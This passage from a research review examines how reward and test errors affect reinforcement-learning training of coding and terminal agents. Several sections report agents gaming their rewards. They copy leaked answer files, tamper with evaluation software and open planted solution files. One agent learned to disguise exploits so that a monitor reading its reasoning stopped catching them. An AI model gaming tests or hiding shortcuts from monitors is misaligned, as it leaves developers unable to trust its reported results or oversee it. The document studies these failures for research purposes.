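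Random errors can do surprisingly little harm. In one study they review, Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, which makes the average $J$ 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though the average $J$ was higher, at 0.4. In an experiment on code, reversing the results of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The theory predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than the size of the loss.

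Consistent errors do more damage if the policy can learn to trigger them. On simple arithmetic tasks, a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python" cut the success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker passed only half of the answers containing the word, the policy didn't exploit the error. An error that is rare at first can therefore still make training fail. Errors of this kind may also explain why SWE-RM's verifier B failed as a training reward despite an AUC of 0.669. A pass/fail verifier with that AUC and random errors would have a $J$ of 0.34 and should only have slowed the agent's learning.

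Some consistent errors do little or no harm. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but didn't change accuracy on other problems. Closer inspection showed that only about half of the supposedly wrong programs were wrong, so comparing a test suite with a stricter one can exaggerate the looser suite's false positive rate.

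A false negative leaves the policy without a reward for a correct answer. In an audit of 226,000 maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, usually written in a format the checker didn't recognise. Correcting such errors during training raised the final average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Gupta and Joshi also collect direct comparisons of better and worse verifiers. Judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. In the code experiment, the best reward was 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter model as the verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Above some level, though, extra accuracy helps little, so avoiding a bad verifier matters more than choosing the best of several good ones, as with chat models. xVerify, a trained checker of maths answers, was far more accurate than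 a standard rule-based one but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

### Repairing the tests in TMax

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how verifier errors affect agents, but two groups have trained terminal agents on tasks before and after removing faulty tests.

Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify each of TMax's 14,601 original tasks by its main fault. The model classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, 10.9% as leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them, and 3.0% as having tests that contradicted the instructions. It found no fault in 7.7%. The same model then rewrote tests or removed leaked answers in 12,440 tasks. The final set of 13,565 consists of these edited tasks and the ones with no fault. The team dropped the other 1,036.

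| Training tasks for Qwen 3.5 9B | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% ± 1.9 | 20.5% ± 1.7 |
| Before repair | 59.8% ± 1.8 | 27.3% ± 1.4 |
| After repair | 65.6% ± 2.0 | 29.6% ± 1.8 |

The repair added 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, a little over two standard errors. The 2.3-point difference on version 2.1 is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and Ivison and colleagues report only one run for each set of tasks.

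The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because removing a leaked answer makes a task harder and dropping 1,036 tasks changes what the agent trains on. A cleaner experiment would use only the tasks whose only fault was weak tests, and train one agent with the old tests and another with the new ones.

Training on the unrepaired tasks still gave 64% of the full gain on Terminal-Bench Lite and 75% on version 2.1. This is compatible with the 76.4% figure, which is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many attempts the tests misjudged. The agent may rarely produce the wrong solutions that a weak test would accept. Ivison and colleagues don't report running the old and new tests on the same saved attempts, which would show how often the results differ.

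They also don't report having the repaired tasks judged again, only a spot check that the environments could be built. Repairs can introduce new errors. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repaired tests written by language models were defective and rejected the known correct solution, replacing false positives with false negatives.

### Filtering out faulty tasks

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes River, a training recipe from Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University that removes faulty tasks instead of repairing them. The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the instructions, tests and environment of each original TMax task, and kept the tasks it judged clean. They then had GPT-5.4 attempt each remaining task twice and removed those it failed both times. This left about 3,500 tasks, fewer than 30% of the original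 set. Ivison and colleagues later adopted the same fault categories for their repair.

Their examples include tests that reward bad work and tests that reject correct work. One task asked the agent to reconstruct a news ticker from a video, but the expected text was in a file the agent could read. The agent's reconstruction was far too inaccurate to pass, so it copied the file and received full reward. Another task asked for the strongest frequency in a signal. An agent correctly found it at position 50,000 but received no reward because the tests expected position 10,000. Only a wrong answer could pass that task, so its $J$ was negative. Averaging $J$ over a whole collection can hide such tasks.

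The judges disagreed widely about how common these faults are. GPT-5.4 called 40.4% of TMax's tests too weak and 35.8% of the tasks clean, while GPT-5.6 Sol called 76.4% of the tests too weak and 7.7% of the tasks clean. Yao, Pang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 tasks without seeing the earlier labels. It found faults in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but also in nine of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. Filtering tasks with a judge like this removes many bad ones but probably leaves many behind.

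The recipe also includes "verifier enhancement", which subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of every token in a turn if the command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn. This discourages the agent from repeating itself, but leaves the tests and any errors in them unchanged.

The results mostly combine the effects of the filter and the repetition penalty. Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning on example attempts, averaged 12.5% on four terminal benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on 3,500 random TMax tasks raised this to 17.7%, and the full River recipe raised it to 19.4%. The 1.7-point difference includes the effect of the repetition penalty, which the team found noticeably improved results over test rewards alone, so the filter probably contributed less than that. Part of the filter's contribution may also come from removing tasks that were too hard rather than tasks with bad tests.

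Yao, Pang and colleagues report much larger benefits for Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, training improved these models' scores by 106% more than TMax did on Terminal-Bench Lite, and by 30% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But they took the TMax scores from its developers' report and ran their own agents on different infrastructure. Ivison and colleagues found that infrastructure alone can affect the results, for instance when faster software installation prevents timeouts. The comparison with random tasks is therefore fairer, though it shows a smaller benefit.

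Two signals can predict success equally well but differ in whether they help train an agent. Checking the result before finishing predicted success with an AUC of 0.632, and avoiding repeated commands predicted it with an AUC of 0.631. Yao, Pang and colleagues built a training signal from each, rewarding checks and penalising repetition. Both signals changed the agent's behaviour as intended, but only the penalty for repetition improved its scores.

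For software bugs, the Qwen Team describes a more thorough filter in *The Verification Horizon*. Its judge explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests, then answers two questions, whether the instructions contain enough information and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. Measured against human labels, the version given examples and the correct patch reached 100% precision and 83% recall on the first question, but 76% precision and 87% recall on the second. Some mismatches were obvious, such as a test suite that required a typing error from the original code.

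The team trained a Qwen model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two other collections of software tasks, and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows these results only as training curves. It also found that tasks that no attempt solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks that most attempts solved. A developer who selects the hardest tasks may therefore end up with unusually many broken tests.

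### When random rewards seem to work

A reward unrelated to correctness has a $J$ of zero, so training on it should not improve a model. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, appeared to contradict this. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

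Researchers have since offered competing explanations. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. They argued that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, in this case working through maths problems in the style of computer code. Another group suspects that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and that the strength of the model matters, because they also found gains outside the Qwen family.

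The dispute is unresolved, but the contamination evidence is a good reason to distrust gains on benchmarks older than the model. It doesn't show that accurate rewards are unnecessary. Training at $J=0$ added only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, which used a different Qwen model.

For terminal agents, this is another reason to include a run with random rewards, especially since most of the experiments use Qwen models. Neither TMax nor River reports such a run. The problem could affect their total gains more than their comparisons between sets of tasks, because both agents in each comparison start from the same model.

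## Does a reward model stay accurate while the agent learns from it?

A reward model usually becomes less accurate as an agent learns from it, because training changes the attempts the model has to score. After enough training, the agent's score can keep rising while its success rate falls. Some fixed rewards have still worked through runs of several hundred steps, so the timing of the decline matters.

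### Old attempts and new ones

A reward model's held-out accuracy depends on which agents made the test attempts. Let $\text{Acc}(s,\pi)$ be the within-task accuracy of reward model $s$ on attempts by policy $\pi$. Researchers measure this before training, on attempts by the starting policy $\pi_0$ or by other agents. But the update at step $t$ depends on $\text{Acc}(s,\pi_t)$, the accuracy on attempts by the current policy, and every update changes that policy.

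Accuracy can fall even if the agent never exploits the reward model. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 95% of pairs in which the failure is obvious, such as a crash, but only 55% of pairs in which it is subtle. If 80% of the policy's failures are obvious, the overall accuracy is

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.55=0.87$$

Training soon removes most of the obvious failures. Once only 20% of the remaining failures are obvious ones, the same reward model has an accuracy of 0.63.

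Accuracy falls further when the agent exploits the reward model's errors. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, including bad ones that the reward model overrates. The reward model is therefore likely to judge the agent's later attempts less accurately than those of an unrelated agent with the same success rate.

### The overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from chat models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised a policy against each of these. They used the large model's score, which they call the gold score, to check whether the policy was really improving.

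The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ be the policy's distance from its starting point. For best-of-$n$ selection and for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero puts the peak at

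$$d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*})=\beta d^{*}$$

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ shrank steadily as they grew. For example, with the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to a distance of 10.3. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a better reward model allowed more training before the gold score peaked, as well as a higher peak.

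Gao and colleagues also found that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They call this weak evidence, and it comes from picking the best of 1,000 responses, without training the policy. But it suggests that held-out loss helps to predict how far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model, at least among reward models trained on the same kind of data.

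Policy size and a KL penalty mattered less than one might expect. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

Random error alone can't produce the decline. If a score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected quality at score $\hat x$ is

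$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

which always rises with the score, though more slowly than the score itself. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the change in the responses. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then meet a policy that writes far longer answers than any in its training data.

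They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward across responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful $K$ by only about 2.3. With $p=1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by about 10%.

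A square-root-logarithmic curve closely fitted the results of the paper's experiments, but these used best-of-$n$ selection and reweighted existing responses, without reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about any others, whereas a real reward model generalises. The result gives reason to doubt that more labels alone will make a reward model safe for long training, but its constants don't transfer to terminal agents.

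Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO.

### An agent whose score kept rising

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, saw overoptimisation in an agent that played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The reward model estimated how likely the agent was to succeed if it took a proposed action, given the history so far. It was trained to predict the average result of earlier attempts that had taken the same action in the same situation. Both the agent and the reward model were versions of Llama 3.2 3B.

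In ALFWorld, with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate reached 82% and then fell to 70% after 400 training steps, while the reward model's score on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether they would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too, so the decline was visible only in the actual success rate. For chat models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports some benefit from using several reward models together.

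After each round, Choudhury collected new attempts, retrained the reward model on them and trained the agent again. Success rose from 64.9% to 73.9% after the first round, 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third. Choudhury attributes the plateau within each round to overoptimisation, but other results in the same paper suggest that the first reward model could still improve the agent. Using it to choose among 16 proposed actions at each turn raised the first-round agent's success from 73.9% to 84.3%, even though that agent had just been trained on its scores. And when Choudhury repeated the first round with the same reward model but prompted the agent to explore different strategies, success peaked at 84%. Poor exploration therefore explains much of that plateau, and retraining the reward model doesn't account for all of the gains in later rounds.

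### SWE-RM on newer agents

A reward model can also become outdated because developers move on to other agents. When Shum and colleagues introduced SWE-RM in December 2025, choosing among 32 attempts raised the success rates of two Qwen3-Coder agents by 10.4 and 7.6 points. In September 2026, Yao and colleagues tested it on two newer models, with these success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Attempts per task | Random pick | SWE-RM's pick | Perfect pick | Share of possible gain |
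|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 | 59.0% | 62.2% | 73.0% | 23% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8 | 58.6% | 61.6% | 76.2% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 64.8% | 66.2% | 76.4% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 8 | 64.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 22% |

SWE-RM still helps when choosing among eight attempts, but only by about three points. The gain is smaller than in the original results partly because there are fewer attempts to choose from. The agents' ability doesn't explain the difference, since picking at random gives success rates between those of the two older agents (51.6% and 67.0%).

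Yao and colleagues suspect that a change of policy and harness hurt SWE-RM, which was trained mostly on Qwen3-Coder attempts in the OpenHands harness, while the new attempts came from other models in mini-SWE-agent. They note that SWE-RM trailed their own method by 6.0 points on Nemotron but only 3.8 on the Qwen model. But those gaps also depend on how well their own method did on each model. SWE-RM beat random picks by almost the same amount on both models (3.0 and 3.1 points), so training mostly on Qwen3-Coder attempts had little visible effect on its results with Nemotron. Testing SWE-RM on both models in OpenHands would help separate the effects of the model and the harness.

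These tests compare different agents, but a policy in training starts close to $\pi_0$ and moves away gradually. There is also some evidence of drift within a single run. The rubrics in Contextual Early Reward (CER) agreed with the tests less often during training than on older attempts.

### Passing more tests while solving fewer tasks

Tests can become less accurate in the same way, even though nobody changes them. Accidental errors in a test matter little while the agent rarely triggers them, but the agent can learn to look for them. *The Verification Horizon* describes such a case, in which the Qwen Team trained a Qwen-Turbo model to fix bugs.

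The team first closed the leaks it knew about, for instance by removing later versions of the code from each project's history, and then reviewed the agent's attempts for suspicious behaviour. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so the earlier fixes seem to have made tampering unrewarding. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72.3% of those passed, so we expect training to make this behaviour more common.

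A behaviour monitor searches the record of each attempt for signs of a shortcut, and a clean success is a pass that the monitor doesn't flag. When the team trained on tests alone, the pass rate stayed high, but clean success fell sharply late in the run. The team then repeated the training and lowered the reward of the attempts the monitor flagged. The total in the table counts both clean and flagged passes.

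| Benchmark | Training | Clean passes | Flagged passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests and monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tests | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tests and monitor | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests and monitor | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

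On average, flagged passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell by 7.7 points, so anyone who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monitor used in training also decides which passes count as clean. If an agent learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, passes using that shortcut would count as clean. The measure may also understate the first agent's ability, since it counts a flagged pass as a failure even if the agent could have fixed the bug without the shortcut. Both errors would exaggerate the gain. Having people read a sample of unflagged passes from each agent would help estimate the exaggeration, but the team reports no such check.

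Judges that only read code and look at screenshots had a different weakness. When the Qwen Team used them to reward web pages, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. Judges of this type had earlier ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, so good agreement before training didn't prevent the problem. The team's alternative was an interactive judge, which opens the page in a browser, carries out planned clicks and other actions, and scores what happens. Policies trained with it got higher test scores, and the length of their code stayed stable. The team shows this only as training curves, but it is plausible that the interactive judge kept the code from growing, because extra code can't raise its score without changing how the page looks or behaves.

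### Measuring shortcuts with planted exploits

A measure of clean success is more convincing if it doesn't depend on the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) provides such a measure for terminal agents by planting exploits that software can detect. It adapts a method that *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced for text games.

The benchmark uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A script adds a folder to each task's environment that holds the reference solution, the tests and a note describing them, as if someone had left it there by accident. Other software records every time the agent opens or changes one of these files, so no person or language model has to judge whether the agent took a shortcut.

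Roth and colleagues ran five agents on all the tasks, without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows how often each agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid leaked information | Avoid solution and test files | Avoid this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
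| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column is probably the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. Asking agents not to cheat roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate rose. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In half of the attempts with a violation, the first violation came in the first quarter of the attempt.

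Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking, since the software detects only the exploits they planted. But opening a file isn't always cheating. The note in the folder describes what the files are for and doesn't forbid reading them. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The rates in the first column are therefore harder to interpret than those measured after an explicit instruction.

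How often a model takes shortcuts also depends on the kind of shortcut. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's specification, four of these models passed 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same four took shortcuts at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but had the lowest rate on ImpossibleBench. We may therefore learn little about one kind of shortcut from a monitor that catches another.

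These rates suggest that a policy can start training with the habit, but they don't measure how reinforcement learning changes it, because the five models had already finished their training. If a training task had such a leak and each of eight attempts had an independent 16% chance of using it, about three in four groups would contain at least one attempt that used the leak, which the trainer could then reinforce.

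### Does every fixed reward fail?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier alongside the agent. The Qwen Team did this with its monitor during training. A language model periodically reviewed recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. But the team published only a comparison between the updated monitor and no monitor. Without a run that kept the original list, we can't tell how much the updates contributed.

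*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, a 2026 Tencent study by Lu, Mao and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test. It trained a 4B model for 160 steps on 256 software tasks with exploitable tests. In the paper's method, a larger model repairs a task's tests whenever automatic checks find that an attempt may have exploited them. A repair takes effect only if the repaired tests block the exploit and still accept known good solutions. The last column below shows the share of 120 other tasks that the agent truly solved at least once in eight tries.

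| Reward during training | Training attempts that exploited the tests | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 24.2% |
| Fixed tests | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Fixed tests, with a penalty from a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Fixed tests, with a penalty from automatic checks | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Fixed tests, ignoring flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
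| Repaired tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

With fixed tests alone, exploits stayed rare for about 50 training steps, rose sharply from step 72 and made up 66% of attempts in the last ten steps. An ordinary run might take longer to reach that point, because this model had already learned from 11,000 example attempts, 3,000 of which contained exploits.

The monitor that read the agent's reasoning also failed. After step 67, it caught less than 1% of the exploits because the agent had learned to disguise them. A monitor that was given only the code kept exploits down to 0.25%. Any reward model that reads an agent's account of its own work could fail the same way.

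However, these results don't support the strong form of the thesis. Training with tests and automatic checks that never changed stayed almost free of exploits for the whole run. Repairing the tests worked better, but its lead over ignoring flagged attempts was eight tasks out of 120, and the published intervals don't include variation between training runs.

For learned reward models, Gao and colleagues predicted what refreshing should achieve. If a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

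$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With the earlier values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, a policy at a distance of 10 has a gold score of 0.8 with one reward model and 6.3 with four used in succession. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large $k$. In practice, the benefit levels off. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation fell with each round but never disappeared, and that there was little further improvement after the third. Choudhury's third round added only 2.3 points. When Wang, Xie and colleagues kept updating a reward model for computer-use agents, success on new kinds of task was only 0.2 points higher than with a fixed one.

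Fixed rewards have also stayed useful through some fairly long runs. With CER's fixed rubrics, average validation success was 57.8% at step 384 and 58.7% at step 512. SWE-RM's scores stayed useful for about 100 steps, and TMax improved its agents over 500 steps with unchanging tests. The number of steps is only a rough guide to when a reward will fail, because failure also depends on how fast the policy changes and whether it can reach an exploit.

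The argument for updating the reward model during training is convincing when training continues indefinitely. For a run of a few hundred steps, a good fixed reward with independent checks may be enough. Updating the reward model with labels from tests can make it less accurate if the agent has already learned to exploit those tests, because the new labels will count the agent's shortcuts as successes.

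## What experiment would settle the question for terminal agents?

A convincing experiment would train the same agent many times, changing only the reward model, and compare the results on tasks whose tests no reward model has seen. It would need about 50 reward models to detect a moderate link between a reward model's accuracy and the agent's success, roughly three times as many as RewardBench 2 used for training. Renting the isolated machines in which the agent works would cost about $270,000, and the GPUs would probably cost at least as much.

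The closest precedent comes from chat models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small policies with 13 reward models, running every combination three times, for a total of 156 runs. They used another reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was sometimes negative. But with 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so even this large experiment could easily have missed a real link.

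### What stays the same in every run

TMax is the natural starting point because its code, tasks and models are public. Every run would follow its published recipe for 500 steps, starting from Qwen 3.5 9B, which gained about nine points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when trained with test rewards. The settings should be the same for every reward model, since tuning them for a particular one could hide the differences the study is meant to measure.

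The 13,565 TMax tasks could be split four ways:

| Use | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Training the policies | 7,565 |
| Training the reward models | 4,000 |
| Measuring the reward models | 1,000 |
| Checking the policies on similar new tasks | 1,000 |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 would provide the main result, because TMax tasks come from one generator and the held-out ones may resemble the training tasks closely.

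The main runs would use the reward model as the only reward, because tests correct many of a reward model's mistakes and so make good and bad reward models harder to tell apart. Developers who have tests will usually want to keep them, so a smaller follow-up could bring the tests back for some training steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a deliberately faulty checker of arithmetic answers. Using a perfect checker once every ten steps mostly rescued runs that would have levelled off early, but runs that would have collapsed needed it every second step.

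The experiment also needs stable infrastructure. While developing TMax, Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after step 300, and found that more reliable sandboxes could prevent this and let training continue smoothly to step 1,000. If some runs used worse sandboxes than others, researchers could mistake a hardware problem for a flaw in the reward model.

### How to vary the reward models

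The main set would have 48 reward models in four groups of 12. The models in the first three groups would all be built on the policy's own base model, so that a mismatch in lineage can't explain the results.

| Group | What changes |
|---|---|
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped at random, from 0% to 40% |
| Training-set size | From 500 to 100,000 attempts |
| Source of attempts | The policy itself, other agents, or mixtures of the two |
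| Independent models | Public reward models and prompted language models |

The first three groups each change one thing, so a difference between agents is easier to explain. The fourth tests whether the same pattern holds for reward models that a developer might choose in practice. Saving one reward model at several stages of its training would also give a range of quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) did this with a four-billion-parameter judge, and the most accurate checkpoint did not train the best policy.

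The reward models need to cover a wide range of accuracy. When Shum and colleagues trained reward models on a policy's own attempts, on Claude's attempts or on a mixture, the AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts varied only from 0.778 to 0.804. If a study halves the spread of accuracy among its reward models, a correlation of 0.5 between accuracy and tasks solved falls to about 0.28, even though accuracy matters as much as before. The study should therefore also report the slope, the number of extra tasks an agent solves per point of accuracy, because it doesn't depend on the range in this way.

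The researchers would use another 12 reward models, in six pairs, to compare random errors with systematic ones. Each pair starts from the same good reward model. One member adds fresh noise to every score, and the other adds a fixed bonus for some irrelevant feature. The researchers choose the size of the noise and of the bonus so that both versions have the same within-task accuracy, for instance 75%. If one then trains a much worse agent than the other, accuracy can't be the reason.

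The choice of feature matters. Egashira and colleagues measure whether a feature goes along with good work by its conditional advantage,

$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^{*}$$

where $S$ is the set of attempts that have the feature and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage each would get from a perfect verifier. They rewarded wrong arithmetic answers that contained a chosen three-word phrase or similar short sequence, and repeated the experiment with many sequences. Common sequences with a negative $C$ tended to make training collapse, while those with a positive $C$ usually made it level off too early. Rare sequences with a negative $C$ mostly died out. For terminal agents, three of the six features should be more common in successful attempts and three in failed ones. That would test whether $C$, which researchers can measure before training, predicts the damage.

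Four further runs would change only the scale or spacing of the scores. Two would divide a good reward model's scores by ten on half of the tasks, and two would replace each score $s$ with $s^3$. Both changes preserve the order of the attempts at each task but could still affect training, because TMax doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the scores on a task doesn't need a run, because the constant cancels.

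### Controls

Three runs would use the test results as the reward, to show how much the agent can learn from this recipe. Three more would use random numbers as the reward, because some Qwen models have improved on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards. The researchers would also test the untrained policy. If the random runs gained almost as much as the runs with good reward models, the experiment would mainly measure the effect of training in general, and the correlations would mean little.

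Every run should train on the same number of kept groups, because the trainer discards far more groups when it uses test rewards than when it uses learned scores. The researchers should also record how many groups each run discarded.

### Predictors to fix in advance

The researchers should publish their list of predictors before the first run, so that they can't pick out a chance correlation afterwards.

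The untrained policy would attempt each of the 1,000 reserved tasks eight times. To measure the reward models, the experiment would have all of them score these same 8,000 attempts, about 6% as many as in one training run. The main predictor would be within-task accuracy, with ties counted as half correct. Pooled AUC, ECE, reward variance within tasks and RM@8 would be secondary predictors, with a stricter standard of significance because there are several.

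Shang and colleagues propose another candidate measure, harm-aware accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's average score for that prompt. Training makes such a response less likely anyway, so the mistake may do no harm. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results of training somewhat better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

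During training, the researchers should measure within-task accuracy again at steps 100, 250 and 500, using the current policy's attempts. These later measurements could help explain why an agent got worse, but they can't count as predictors because a developer choosing a reward model doesn't have them yet.

### Outcomes to fix in advance

Task success would be the share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 attempts that pass at step 500. The step should be fixed in advance, because comparing the policies' best versions can give the opposite answer to comparing their final versions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares a policy that learned from a judge trained for the job with one that learned from the same judge without that training. The policy with the trained judge reached a higher peak, a rating of 803 on the paper's scale, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, behind the other policy's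 542.

To distinguish clean success from task success, the study needs tasks that agents can pass by taking shortcuts. Ivison and colleagues did a light check of their 9B agent for reward hacking and found two clear cases, both of which failed the tests. If shortcuts pass that rarely, the two measures will be nearly equal. The study could plant detectable leaks, as Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench does. Roth and colleagues provide a script that adds such leaks to any task in the format of Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench. In every training run, the same share of tasks, perhaps one in ten, should contain a leak. The final evaluation should use both the ordinary tasks and copies with leaks, and people should read a sample of the passing attempts to look for shortcuts that nobody planted.

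The researchers could measure stability as the drop from a run's best success rate to its rate at step 500, and call a run collapsed if its final rate is below the untrained policy's. They could measure speed as the number of steps a run needs to achieve half the gain of the test-trained agents. Both measures require evaluating the agents regularly during training, for instance every 50 steps on the 1,000 similar tasks.

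For a developer, the most useful summary may be what Shang and colleagues call regret:

$$\text{regret}=100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain with any reward model, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain with the one that looked best beforehand. If the best agent gains nine points and the agent trained with the most accurate reward model gains seven, the regret is 22%. The highest of 48 measured gains will be partly due to luck, so the researchers should repeat the leading runs before calculating the regret.

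### How many reward models?

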